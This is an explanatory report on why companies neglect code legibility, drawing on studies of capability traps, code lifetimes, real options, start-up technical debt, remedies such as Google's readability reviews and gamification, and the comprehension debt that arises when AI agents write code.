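The closest evidence to a controlled comparison comes from the chemical company Du Pont, which Repenning and Sterman describe in the 2001 article. An internal study in 1991 found that Du Pont spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance than the industry leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment was available 10 to 15 percent less. Cost cuts can produce this result because managers must still repair critical equipment when it breaks, so they cut planned maintenance. More equipment then breaks, and the repairs take mechanics away from prevention.

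A team at Du Pont built a simulation of this cycle and turned it into a game that let mechanics play plant managers and experience years of decline in a few hours. At plants that adopted the team's program by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12 percent with each doubling of operating experience, and maintenance costs fell by 20 percent. At 23 comparable plants that didn't adopt it, the time between failures rose by only 5 percent and costs went up by 7 percent. This wasn't a randomized trial, and better-run plants may have been readier to adopt the program. The comparison also doesn't show that the trap caused the neglect, since prevention can pay off even if a company had neglected it for some other reason.

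BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, which used the same game, provides more direct evidence of neglect that continued after its costs were plain. One team there spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years. According to Repenning and Sterman, they had believed that there was no time or money for improvement and that such problems were beyond their control. Maintenance costs at the refinery rose by 30 percent in the program's first six months, but managers persisted because the game had prepared them for the increase. The program may not account for all of the later gains, because BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, which gave the people who stayed another reason to try harder.

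Repenning and Sterman chose one dramatic success and one dramatic failure at the carmaker, and interviewed people after both programs had ended. They acknowledge that findings from two programs in one company can be generalized only so far, and that hindsight may have biased what people told them. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference paper, looks for the same cycle in public transport, foster care and health care. It reports that empirical work until then had centered on manufacturing and petrochemicals, and it doesn't claim definitive evidence for its own examples. For software, the evidence consists mainly of Rahmandad's comparison and practitioners' reports.

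The theory also has to account for the many companies that cut corners without collapsing. *Making the Numbers?* (Repenning and Henderson, 2010) models firms that manage their earnings to meet short-term targets. If a firm's capability is above a tipping threshold, this smooths its revenue with few long-term consequences. Below the threshold, the same practice can start an accelerating decline. The published version cites considerable research in which firms that sacrificed long-term investment often benefited. A software team might therefore skip legibility work before one release without lasting harm, then do serious damage by skipping it again a year later. Output rises at first in both cases, so the team can't use it to tell which side of the threshold it is on.

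## When is it right to leave code hard to read?

A team that skips legibility work under pressure may be falling into a capability trap, or it may be betting sensibly that it will soon throw the code away. The 40-hour module looks like such a good investment partly because the company in the example uses it for 36 months. Companies often scrap code much sooner because a product fails or a new system replaces the old one, and the hours spent making the code legible are then mostly wasted.

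### How the chance of scrapping changes the sum

Suppose that every month there is a chance *q* that the company scraps the module before it saves anything that month. The expected savings from the legibility work are then

$$E = 3\sum_{t=1}^{36}(1-q)^t$$

At a 5 percent monthly chance, the expected savings are 48 hours, which still justifies 40 hours of work. At 8 percent, they are about 33 hours, and the company would be right to leave the module hard to read. The break-even chance is about 6.4 percent a month, or 5.6 percent if the company also discounts future savings at 10 percent a year.

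A company that scrapped its modules at 6.4 percent a month would lose half of them within 11 months, which is fast. But the 40-hour module is an unusually good investment. If the same work saved 1.5 hours a month instead of 3, it would still save 54 hours over 36 months, but the break-even chance of being scrapped would fall to about 1.7 percent a month, a rate at which half the modules would still be in use after three years.

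Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, uses this reasoning to defend the whole industry. In *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017), he argues that companies are probably better off not investing in maintainable software, because they don't maintain most software for long. In *Source code has a brief and lonely existence* (2020), he adds that the few programs that last have to repay the investment in the rest. He also reports that about 60 percent of the functions in a sample of open-source code were only ever modified by one author. That author needs less help than a stranger would, although Jones has no data on how many people read the functions without changing them.

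In a 2012 post on Shape of Code, Jones worked out how large the savings have to be. Suppose a company spends a share *i* more on its work in order to cut maintenance by a share *b*. Let *d* be the development cost, *m* the yearly maintenance cost, *s* the share of systems that survive each year, and *y* the longest time in years that any system lasts. The investment pays off if

$$\frac{b}{i} + b > 1 + \frac{d}{m}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s(1-s^{y})}$$

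In data on 158 IBM systems, five years of maintenance cost about as much as development, so *d*/*m* is 5. Jones took a survival rate of 60 percent, treated the last fraction as roughly 1, and concluded that savings must be six times the investment. A company that spent 10 percent more on development would have to cut maintenance by 55 percent. A cut that large is about the difference between the worst and the healthy files in Tornhill and Borg's data, so few improvements would save enough.

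But the same post uses a survey of 95 Japanese mainframe systems to estimate that 88 percent survived each year. At that rate, with a five-year limit, the right-hand side of the formula is about 2.4, and a 22 percent cut in maintenance would be enough. Jones's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how long software lasts.

### How long does code last?

*Software evolution* (Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia, 2021), the largest study of individual lines of code, tracked 290 million lines in 89 open-source projects. In the median project, half of the lines had been changed or deleted after 2.4 years, and in the middle half of projects this took between 1.5 and 4.3 years. Code can last much longer, though. *The half-life of code & the ship of Theseus* (2016) found that about 40 percent of lines in Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code, were still there after ten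 years.

Results like these depend on when a line counts as gone. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) studied 120 TypeScript projects. Half of the lines were gone within 1.3 years if moving or rewriting a line counted as losing it, but within 3.0 years if only deletion did. The longer figure is the better guide for decisions about legibility, because a maintainer has to understand a line before rewriting it. Even 3.0 years probably understates how long modules last, since maintainers also delete single lines from modules that stay in use.

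There is less evidence on how long whole systems last. A 2018 post on Shape of Code estimated a half-life of 4.1 years for 134 Google services and 7.1 years for mainframe software from the 1990s. The Google figure is probably too low because it covers only services that the company has withdrawn.

The table converts these lifetimes into a monthly chance of scrapping and shows what the 40-hour module could then expect to save.

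| What the lifetime describes | Half gone after | Monthly chance | Expected savings, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even for the 40-hour module | 0.9 years | 6.4% | 40 |
| TypeScript lines, with moves and rewrites as deaths | 1.3 years | 4.3% | 53 |
| Lines in the median project of Spinellis and colleagues | 2.4 years | 2.4% | 71 |
| TypeScript lines, followed through rewrites | 3.0 years | 1.9% | 77 |
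| Withdrawn Google services | 4.1 years | 1.4% | 84 |
| Mainframe software | 7.1 years | 0.8% | 93 |

The 40-hour module would be worth tidying at all of these lifetimes. If tidying a module saved half as much, it would be worthwhile only at the last two. The risk that code will be scrapped is therefore a good reason to leave much of it hard to read, but a poor one when people work on the code a lot.

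These figures leave out the code most likely to disappear. Spinellis and colleagues chose active projects with at least ten years of history, and warn that their results don't apply to the many projects that stop early. Gurov chose popular projects more than two years old. Neither sample represents prototypes or one-off research scripts, such as those at AI labs. For that code, an 8 percent chance of disappearing each month may be realistic.

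Two 2026 studies give companies no reason to treat code written by AI agents as disposable. *Will It Survive?* compared agents' code with human code in 215 open-source projects and found that people did not modify the agents' code sooner. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, made the comparison in 88 ways. Code from agents working under human supervision mostly lasted longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the method.

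### Can anyone tell which code will last?

A company could avoid this problem if it knew in advance which modules it would keep. Gurov tested how well a model could predict a line's removal from up to 196 facts known when someone adds the line, such as its author, its file and the size of the change. Within a project, the model ranked lines by their risk of removal barely better than chance, scoring about 0.55 where chance is 0.5. Lines mostly disappear in bulk, when a team drops a feature or replaces a module, and little about an individual line predicts that decision.

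This partly supports Jones. The model was given only the code's history, while a product manager may know that a feature is a three-month trial. Also, other things being equal, projects near the top of Gurov's range removed code 12.5 times as fast as those near the bottom, so a company may be able to estimate the risk for each of its products even if it can't do so for each module.

Small edits were easier to predict, with a score of 0.71. That is useful for legibility, because maintainers have to understand the code when they edit it.

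### Waiting until a module proves itself

A company that can't tell which modules will last can wait to decide which ones to make readable. In *Software Design*, Sullivan proposed that engineers should treat design as irreversible investment in assets of uncertain value and judge it using the theory of financial options. A financial option is the right, without the obligation, to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. It is valuable because its holder can see what happens before deciding. A real option is the same kind of right over something other than a financial asset, such as a factory or a program. A company that leaves a module messy has a real option to tidy it later.

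Dividing a program into modules gives the company a separate option to tidy each one, so it can tidy only those that last. *A Case for Using Real Options Pricing Analysis to Evaluate Information Technology* cites a 1994 working paper by Baldwin and Clark that connects modularity with real options.

Suppose a company scraps some modules as failed experiments after three months and keeps the rest for 36. Tidying a module at once takes 40 hours and saves 108 hours if the module lasts, or 9 if it is scrapped. If the author waits three months, only the surviving modules need the 40 hours of work, and tidying each one still saves 99 hours. The table shows the average net saving per module. Its last column assumes that the delayed work takes 80 hours because the author has forgotten the code or left.

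| Chance that the module lasts | Tidy at once | Wait three months | Wait, and the work takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.3 | 17.7 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 18.5 | 29.5 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 48.2 | 47.2 | 15.2 |

If a module has an even chance of surviving, tidying it immediately is worthwhile, but waiting is better. Tidying immediately is better only when more than about 78 percent of modules survive.

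The advantage of waiting three months comes from learning which modules are likely to last. If every module had the same chance of being scrapped each month, one that had lasted a year would be no safer than a new one, and the work of making it readable would have less time to be useful. Real code seems to become safer with age. Spinellis and colleagues found that in every project the risk to a line fell as it aged. In a project with their median figures, about 11 percent of new lines would disappear in the first month, but under 2 percent of the remaining lines would disappear in the thirteenth.

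Amram (2004) argues against valuing software as options in *Why Real Options Is the Wrong Approach to Software Valuation*, and suggests that academics turned to them because developers lack a correct and comfortable way to value their projects. The standard formulas for pricing options rely on a market price for the underlying asset, which a billing module doesn't have. The example above needs no such formula, but it does need an estimate of how many modules will survive, and a team that wants to skip the work has a motive to guess low.

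### When waiting fails

The last column of the table shows the main danger. If the module has an even chance of surviving, waiting is no longer better than tidying at once when the later work takes more than 62 hours. A newcomer who has to work out what the module does before renaming and rearranging it could easily take that long.

Anyone who understands the code can improve its names and structure later, but the reasons behind a design may be lost when the author leaves. If a ten-minute note of those reasons would save a maintainer five hours, it is worth writing when there is more than about a 3 percent chance that somebody will need it. So even for code that will probably be scrapped, a company should usually have the author write the note and can leave the restructuring for later.

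Waiting also fails if nobody ever goes back. An author with present bias will postpone the work every quarter, and Bittencourt and Maciel found that teams needed a stronger case to repay technical debt than to take it on. The option to tidy a module later has value only if someone will use it, and a plan to do so is credible only if the team knows what event will trigger the work and who will allocate time for it.

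### Start-ups that take on debt deliberately

Start-ups have the best reason to write messy code, and some do it deliberately. Besker, Martini and colleagues (2018), in *Embracing Technical Debt, from a Startup Company Perspective*, interviewed 16 people at seven start-ups in Sweden and New Zealand. All seven had built up significant technical debt in their early days. One interviewee said that "you'd be silly" to build something without debt before proving that people would pay for it. A participant at another company estimated that shortcuts had cut spending to 10 percent of what the whole product would otherwise have cost, which would have saved the other 90 percent if the product had failed.

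That estimate is one person's recollection, and it covers every kind of shortcut. Leaving out explanations and good names would save far less than 90 percent. The benefits interviewees described came mainly from releasing sooner, which brought in feedback and revenue. One founder thought the company would have taken longer to win a contract if it hadn't taken on the debt. The calculation for the 40-hour module leaves out these benefits, because it values an hour of the author's time the same whenever it falls. If spending 40 hours on legibility before a launch could lose the company a customer, the company is risking much more than 40 hours of work.

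Five of the seven start-ups had already carried out a large refactoring or redesign, as the options argument implies they should, and the other two planned one. Interviewees described two triggers, proof that customers would pay and the hiring of new developers. Existing developers knew their way around the messy code, but new ones didn't and tended to copy it. Besker and colleagues call this kind of technical debt contagious and advise start-ups to remove it before the team grows.

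Some start-ups made the opposite mistake. One participant suspected that the senior developers their company had hired, who were used to thorough testing, had over-engineered the product. Shortcuts taken by outsiders also worked out badly. Two companies paid consultancies to build their first version and later replaced most of it, with significant delays and extra expense. One interviewee said the consultants had done what their contract required with as little effort as possible. This is another example of the split incentive and has little to do with a sensible bet on an uncertain product.

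A larger survey is less encouraging. *Exploration of Technical Debt in Start-ups*, by Klotins, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues, analysed answers about 86 start-ups, mostly from founders. Active companies reported less technical debt than those that had closed or been acquired. Debt may have contributed to the closures by making it harder to change a product that customers didn't want. But Klotins and colleagues suggest that active teams may also have plenty of debt without noticing it, because they remember what the code doesn't explain, and that the debt shows when another team takes over. Founders of failed companies may also judge their code more harshly in hindsight. The survey collected opinions at a single point in time, so we can't tell from it which of these explanations are right.

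### The systems that people regret

Almost everyone who has worked in software can describe an old system that somebody should have documented years ago. These stories are weak evidence of underinvestment, because people rarely complain about hard-to-read code that a company deleted after two months.

Suppose a company builds ten modules that would each take 40 hours to make legible, scraps seven in the first month, and uses the other three for 36 months. Making all ten legible at the start would have taken 400 hours and saved 324, or 108 on each of the three that lasted, for a net loss of 76 hours. Three years later, the maintainers of the remaining modules can correctly show that the work would have saved a net 68 hours on each, but the company could not have known at the start which three to choose.

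Jones blames survivorship bias (judging only by the software that lasted) for the common belief that software costs more to maintain than to develop. In the mainframe data, maintenance over an application's whole life cost on average only 0.81 times as much as development. Yet at any given moment, about 79 percent of the applications still being maintained would end up costing more to maintain than to develop, and 51 percent would end up costing more than five times as much. When someone objected that critical systems from decades ago were still running, Jones (2018), in *Development vs maintenance*, replied that short-lived software isn't around long enough to be noticed.

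*Most software dies young*, a response to Jones's findings, accepts them but points out that successful software survives. The company can usually see which software has succeeded, so survivorship bias can excuse leaving the three modules untidy in their first month, but not in month four, when the other seven are gone.

A reader of Jones's 2017 post objected that companies may cancel badly designed programs because of their design. If so, illegible code looks short-lived partly because it is illegible, and its short lifetime can't justify leaving it hard to read. Jones answered that, in his experience, companies willingly spend a lot of money on systems that are expensive to maintain. Neither had data on the question.

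### What would separate rational neglect from underinvestment?

A company can't tell whether it was right to leave code hard to read by inspecting its current code, which includes only the modules that survived. It would need a record of every module it built, showing how long the team expected the module to last when they built it and when it was scrapped, if it was. A team that expected a module to last three years and still left it hard to read can't later justify that choice by saying it didn't know how long the module would last.

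If a company has good reasons for neglecting legibility, its messy code should be mostly in trials, prototypes and parts that people seldom change, and it should tidy a module once people depend on it. If the oldest and most often changed modules are as hard to read as last month's experiments, uncertainty about their future can't be the reason for the neglect. A company could check this by comparing how often people change each file with how long newcomers take to understand it.

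Even then, a company would need to know how much the legibility work saves. Tornhill and Borg have data on how long tasks take in good and bad files but not on how long the files last, while Gurov has data on lifetimes but not on working hours. A company could collect both by giving developers extra time for legibility on a random half of its new modules, then recording the maintenance hours and scrapping date for every module. That would also answer the reader's objection to Jones, because if illegibility gets code scrapped, the company would scrap more of the modules that got no extra time.

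## Which remedies have organizations tried, and did they work?

Studies of the remedies that companies have tried are less rigorous than that experiment would be. The best ones measure an outcome, such as faults or working hours, before and after a change. Others record only people's perceptions, gathered through surveys and interviews. For some remedies, there is little more than an anecdote from one person or team.

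| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protected time for improvement | Pressure for output | Outcome, from before-and-after comparisons |
| Encouragement, rewards and points | Little personal benefit from the work | Perception |
| Teams that run what they build | Split incentives | Anecdote |
| Mandatory review and readability rules | Hidden quality | Outcome for review time, perception for code quality |
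| Quality gates before release | Hidden quality and deadline pressure | Perception |
| Safety regulation | Harm that falls on people outside the company | Perception |

### Protected time

The most direct way out of a capability trap is to reserve hours for improvement that managers can't move to features when a deadline approaches. But a small reserve may not be enough. *A Preliminary Model for Managing Technical Debt in an Agile Environment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which new features create debt and some repairs go wrong. Debt grows if the team's average share of time on repairs is below a threshold, and tends to shrink if it is above. As an illustration, if every 100 hours of feature work create 20 hours of repairs and a tenth of all repair time is wasted, the team has to spend about 18 percent of its time on repairs to keep its debt from growing. A reserve of 10 percent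 would only slow the growth.

*Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) describes Better Engineering, a program that Meta, the owner of Facebook, started in 2016. Its guideline is that teams should spend 20 to 30 percent of their engineering effort on improving code and tools. The researchers searched for words such as "cleanup" and "refactoring" and found that about 14 percent of code changes were improvement work. Changes vary in size, so this figure can't show whether teams meet the guideline. Only 4.3 percent of changes carried the program's name, so the researchers infer that engineers did most of the improvement work on their own initiative.

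To see whether planned code improvements helped, researchers at Meta followed one part of the company through six months of work such as deleting unused code and breaking up large components. They compared changes to the affected files in the three months before and after the work, and they report substantial gains in quality and speed. The study measured results, but all the researchers worked for Meta, and three months is short. If the teams picked files that had recently caused trouble, some of those files would probably have improved anyway.

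Mockus and colleagues also summarize an earlier study of a 7-million-line system. Its developers rebuilt a part of about 30,000 lines that 40 people had modified over five years. User-reported defects almost disappeared, the code shrank by half, and each later change took 11 percent less effort. An 11 percent saving would equal the 3 hours a month in the module example only if maintainers spent about 27 hours a month changing the module. Protected time therefore has to go to code that people change a lot.

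Engineers left to choose for themselves may avoid the most tangled files, because these often belong to several teams and changing them takes a lot of coordination. The researchers gave one team a list of its files with measures such as the number of authors, past outages and the share of changes made by people who had left. The engineers replied that they already knew many of the files at the top of the list were bad and were improving them or planning to. One engineer had already split up a file that people kept adding to, but said this "didn't cause a change in developers behaviors".

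### Encouragement and rewards

Managers can also ask for better code without setting aside any time for it. In *The use of incentives to promote Technical Debt management*, Besker, Martini and Bosch (2021) surveyed 258 practitioners, most of them at seven Scandinavian companies, about four ways of keeping technical debt down. Respondents answered on a six-point scale, and the table lists those who only "somewhat" agreed separately.

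| Respondents who said that they or their team were explicitly | Agreed at least somewhat | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to keep debt down | 60.3% | 33.7% |
| Penalized for not keeping it down | 17.5% | 6.5% |
| Forced to keep it down, for example before release | 15.6% | 6.8% |
| Rewarded for keeping it down | 14.3% | 4.5% |

All seven companies had said they aimed to reduce technical debt, so the figure for encouragement is probably higher than in the industry as a whole.

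The researchers then interviewed 32 of the respondents in groups at all seven companies. None of the companies had a program that rewarded any particular behavior, and none of the interviewees knew of penalties such as fines. Some of the respondents who had reported rewards or penalties may have meant praise or criticism.

The interviewees all thought encouragement was highly effective, but they disagreed about rewards. Some thought a reward would keep people aware that technical debt mattered. Others saw clean code as part of the craft, and one said that paying for it "sends the wrong signals". Several feared that people would create debt to be paid for removing it. "I could introduce a large technical debt item and then refactor it," one said. Rewards would also be a problem for honest developers, as the multitask model predicts, because someone who fixes debt as soon as it appears has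 no visible work to reward.

Besker and colleagues conclude that encouragement can significantly affect the amount of technical debt in software. But they did not measure debt, so the study shows only that practitioners believe this.

A follow-up at a much larger company suggests that managers' encouragement may not reach their staff. The company had about 385,000 employees and was already running an initiative on technical debt. In a survey of 26 managers and 46 technical staff, about 91 percent of the managers said they encouraged teams to avoid and remove debt, but only 46 percent of the technical staff felt that their managers did. Among the technical staff, 79 percent felt that their colleagues encouraged it, and 56 percent felt that their managers encouraged them to take on debt deliberately when it brought benefits.

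Follow-up interviews suggest that managers and technical staff had different kinds of debt in mind. Managers encouraged teams to remove small problems that stood in the way of the next features, which a team could do in 10 to 20 percent of its time. Developers and architects also wanted to restructure large parts of the system, but senior managers usually gave features priority over that work. In complex projects, teams often underestimated how long features would take and used the time reserved for repairs to finish them. Even a senior product manager with a technical background often turned down large repairs because the architects hadn't made a business case for them, and architects said they struggled to estimate the interest on the debt.

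### Points for cleaner code

Points on a scoreboard are a milder reward than money. Foucault, Storey and colleagues (2018), in *Gamification*, studied them at Pôle Emploi, France's unemployment benefits agency. An automatic checker had found more than 15,000 problems in one of the agency's central programs, which had been running for ten years. It estimated that the repairs would take 2,000 working days, or about 143 for each of the program's 14 developers. The developers found the size of the backlog demotivating.

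The agency adopted Themis, a tool that gave developers points for each problem they removed, deducted points for each one they added, and ranked them on a leaderboard. Managers decided how many points each kind of problem was worth and could set challenges for the whole group. After three months, the researchers surveyed the managers and developers. All three managers and the eight developers who replied thought that Themis had helped to reduce the debt, although one developer added that people weren't making more repairs than before.

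Themis's points seem to have affected the code developers added more than the code they repaired. Developers cared most about avoiding negative points, and some began checking their code more carefully before submitting it. Some also repaired files they already had to change for other reasons, which is where legibility is most likely to be useful. But one developer complained that colleagues with unfinished work were tidying files nobody changed, to win points. The managers said this was incidental and that they were watching for it. One manager said that experienced developers, who already took care not to create debt, felt Themis had nothing to offer them.

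Managers and developers had to adjust the rules several times. The contest originally had no end, so anyone who fell behind had little hope of catching up, and the agency asked for scores to restart every three weeks. The managers also switched off a rule against circular links between parts of the program, because undoing those early design choices would have cost too much. The team debated whether adding a problem should lose a developer more points than fixing one earned, and voted that developers who fixed their own mistakes should neither gain nor lose points.

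The equal points chosen in that vote also remove an incentive to create debt in order to fix it. Themis allowed managers to deduct 5 points for breaking a rule and award 10 for repairing the damage, so a developer could earn 5 points by doing both. With equal points, a developer gains nothing by doing this. The three-week restart may have reopened a small loophole, since a developer with no chance of winning one contest could break rules at no real loss and repair the damage for points in the next. The researchers don't report anyone doing this.

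The measured debt fell steadily, but the agency had moved to new servers and changed the checker's settings, and the researchers thought any statistical analysis would be unreliable. They had also helped design Themis, and one of them worked for the company that sells it. The measured debt included only problems that the checker could find.

### Teams that run what they build

A company can remove a split incentive between teams by having each team maintain and operate the software it writes, although a reorganization could still hand that software to another team. A team whose members all know the code may also feel little need to explain it, which could make the code harder for a newcomer to read.

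The evidence is two remarks from interviews by Besker and colleagues, both about who owns code rather than who runs it. One interviewee recalled that the company had relied on encouragement while developers took pride in a product that felt like "your baby". It introduced compulsory rules as it grew, though not about technical debt. Another interviewee, at a company where several teams worked on the same code, wanted common, enforced rules so that the code would look the same whichever team had last worked on it. Both remarks fit the idea that owners take better care of code, but neither interviewee compared teams that run their software with teams that hand it to others to run. Mockus and colleagues recommend strong ownership for code whose authors have left Meta, but they didn't test its effect.

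### Google's readability reviews

Google has the best-documented system for checking legibility before code enters the codebase. Every change needs approval from another engineer, from an owner of that part of the code, and from somebody with "readability", a certificate that Google grants separately for each language. According to Google's account of its review process, one reviewer usually gives all three approvals. Certified authors can give the readability approval for their own changes.

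Google's *Knowledge Sharing* traces the company's readability certification to Craig Silverstein, its third employee, who reviewed every new hire's first major piece of code line by line. Engineers now earn the certificate by sending their changes to a central group of volunteer reviewers, who comment on structure, documentation and tests as well as style. Engineers get fewer comments as they learn the standards, until the reviewers certify them. About 20 percent of Google's engineers are taking part at any time, as authors or reviewers. Because the reviewers come from across the company, they are less likely than a teammate to know the project, and their judgment is closer to that of a future maintainer.

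The system takes a lot of time and effort. Teams with no certified member must find a reviewer elsewhere, changes may go through extra rounds of comments, and the number of reviewers must grow with the company. Reviewers can also misdirect their effort. In Modern Descartes' *Readability*, a former readability mentor recalls submitting a small improvement to a former intern's research code. The reviewer criticized the entire file, which the mentor estimates cost Google $5,000 in lost productivity.

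Google exempts code that it expects to be short-lived, such as experiments that can't reach its live services. This makes sense if most of that code soon disappears. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) reports that one Google team has similarly stopped commenting on the style of disposable code that AI agents write.

Some engineers came to see Google's readability process as a hazing ritual, especially once automatic tools could check formatting. The people in charge of C++ and Java at Google asked the company's productivity researchers whether the process was worth the time. Jaspan, one of those researchers, recounts in *Measuring Engineering Productivity* that the language leads promised to abolish it if the benefits didn't justify the costs. Few of the other remedies were tested with the option of dropping them.

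Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, in *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, compared about 205,000 code reviews from before, during and after the authors' certification, controlling for the size of the change, the number of reviewers and the author's time at the company. After certification, authors spent about 10 percent less time responding to reviewers' comments in both C++ and Java. Reviewers spent 4.5 percent less time on C++ changes, but the difference for Java wasn't statistically significant. In a survey that didn't include engineers who gave up, 87 percent of those who completed the C++ process and 88 percent of those who completed the Java process called the experience positive overall.

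Google kept the system. The time savings are real but modest, and they come when the code is written. An engineer who spends two hours a week responding to comments would save about 12 minutes of that, or about nine hours a year, which has to make up for the extra reviews before certification. Those figures leave out any benefit to the maintainers who read the code years later, which is the main reason for having such a system. Jaspan explains that the researchers had no measure of code quality that they trusted, so they asked engineers to rate their own code. The study also predates Google's heavy use of AI to write code, which produced about 75 percent of its new code by April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

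Scientists who write software have a similar opinion of code review. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of research software engineers, 99 percent agreed at least somewhat that review improves code. Their most common reason was that it makes code more correct, though one respondent wrote, "You cannot test readability alone". This survey also recorded perceptions, not measured improvements in the code.

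### Gates before release

A quality gate stops a release until the software passes a check, so a team can't skip the check to meet a deadline. Besker and colleagues conducted interviews at seven companies. None had a gate for technical debt, although all had compulsory rules about things like coding standards, documentation and tests.

Some interviewees wanted a gate because it would spare them from asking for permission. One said that the engineers "really want to do it" but usually had no funding, and that a rule would require the company to fix the debt. A gate would help with the problem Bittencourt and Maciel found, that a shortcut needs little justification but its repair needs authorization. The interviewees recommended starting with encouragement and adding compulsory rules only if that wasn't enough. They mentioned no harm from gates, but they had no experience with one for debt.

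Penalties are a harsher form of the same idea. Besker and colleagues cite a 2010 study of software organizations in which developers paid fines for unsuccessful submissions. The fines reduced defects in daily coding but didn't lead programmers to do their best work. One interviewee predicted that people who faced penalties for technical debt would "sweep it under the carpet". A gate that checks only what a program can detect has a similar weakness, because a team can pass it with documentation that explains nothing.

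### Safety regulation

Software in cars and aircraft must pass much stricter checks because its failures can kill people. For *How Regulations of Safety-Critical Software Affect Technical Debt* (2019), Besker, Martini and Bosch interviewed 19 practitioners who worked under international safety standards. They came from three companies, one in the car industry, one in aeronautics, and one a consultancy working mainly on defense and aeronautics.

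Interviewees said that because later changes are so expensive, the companies write code more carefully at the start, with stricter guidelines and more reviews. But once a system is certified, even a small cleanup can require new safety analysis, updated documents, simulations and recertification. One interviewee said that changing a vehicle's software could mean driving 100,000 kilometers to check that everything still worked. So engineers often leave the technical debt alone or build a work-around, which one interviewee called "very, very common".

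If recertifying the 40-hour module took more than 68 hours, it would cancel out the net saving, even without discounting. The company would then be right to leave the module as it is, and the option to tidy it later would be worth nothing. Legibility work therefore has to come before certification.

Some of the neglect may still be a mistake. None of the three companies systematically compared the cost of a repair with its benefits. They could estimate the cost of recertification but not the hours that clearer code would save, so they leaned toward doing nothing. Besker, Martini and Bosch conclude that the rules can be counterproductive, because work-arounds make the software harder to maintain. But they didn't measure debt or interview people working on similar unregulated software. Retesting is meant to protect drivers and passengers, which may justify a larger maintenance bill.

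In the car industry, engineers sometimes put a fix into a less strictly graded software component than the one where it belongs, to avoid extra work. The industry's standard grades components from A, the least strict, to D. One interviewee estimated that each step up multiplies the working time by ten, so a component at level D would take a thousand times as long as one at level A. One company gave users instructions for working around known technical debt by hand, because repairing it was too expensive.

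The interviewees thought dividing a system into separate components helped most, since a change to one component then requires less retesting. But it also makes it easier to put a work-around in a component with a lower grade.

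## What changes when AI agents write and maintain the code?

Google's readability reviews, like most of the other remedies, rest on the assumption that one person writes the code and another has to read it later. AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing code. An agent can now replace the author, the maintainer or both, so every term in the lifetime payoff needs to be reassessed.

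### Cheap to write, slow to check

The first change is that making code legible takes less work. An agent can rename variables, split up a long function, write tests and draft a user guide in minutes. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 people at 12 organizations who build agents for software work, and on a survey of 80 practitioners. Eighteen of the interviewees used such agents in their own daily work. Sixteen said they now built things faster, and none reported a slowdown.

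Somebody still has to check whether an agent's explanation is right. The agent may correctly describe what a module does but give a plausible, false reason for it, because nobody wrote down the real one. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, warns that a team that lets AI write its documentation may only appear to understand its system, which makes the lack of understanding harder to notice. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said, "We effortlessly write code, but we put a lot of effort into reviewing it."

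Suppose an agent drafts all the legibility work on the 40-hour module, and the module's human author needs 8 hours to check the result. The 8 hours are a guess. The company's net saving would rise from 68 hours to 100, and almost any author would have a reason to do the work. Even an author who stays for a year, does a quarter of the maintenance and so gets back only 9 hours would come out an hour ahead.

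A checked guide and an unchecked one look the same. A manager could at least notice when a guide was missing, but now an author with a close deadline can hand in the agent's draft and appear to have done the 8 hours of work they skipped.

### An author with no memory

A human author can usually answer questions about a module for a few months after writing it. An agent may keep no memory between sessions except the notes its developers have it store, so in effect the author is gone once the code is finished. The person who asked for the code is still available but may not know it well.

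In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood code they had written and code they had generated. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone, produced a second by chatting with a language model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, people searched the code they had written 20 percent faster than the code they had generated, and found 11 percent more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

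Each program was a single method, the model was a fairly small one running on the researchers' own hardware, and the search came soon after the programming. The gap could be much wider for thousands of lines after several months, but this experiment didn't test that. Earlier experiments that Oertel and colleagues summarize mostly found similar results. Among 54 students who built a website, those who used an agent remembered substantially less about their own code than those who used a chatbot. But a study of 21 people found no major difference in understanding between those who worked with AI and those who worked without it.

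One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees explained that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth, so a model, unlike a person, can't ask a developer why the code looks as it does. If a model also wrote the code, there may be nobody to ask. The ten-minute note of reasons is therefore more useful than before. The person who set the task has to supply the reasons when the code is written, since only that person knows what the code was for.

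### Comprehension debt

In a 2025 blog post, Jason Gorman introduced the term "comprehension debt" for the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to change that code safely. Unlike technical debt, which is in the code, comprehension debt is a lack of understanding among people, so it can grow while the code stays tidy and passes every test.

Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, studied how it builds up, using 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden. The students worked in teams of four to six for eight weeks on an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting, and could use any AI tools they liked. Ahmad found four habits that added to the debt:

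- accepting code without knowing why it worked
- asking a chatbot about fragments of code when it couldn't see the rest of the project
- leaning on AI until they made less effort to work things out themselves
- missing the AI's mistakes because they knew too little to spot them

The first three made the fourth more likely. The debt often caused problems weeks later, when a feature had to change. One student reported having "a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax".

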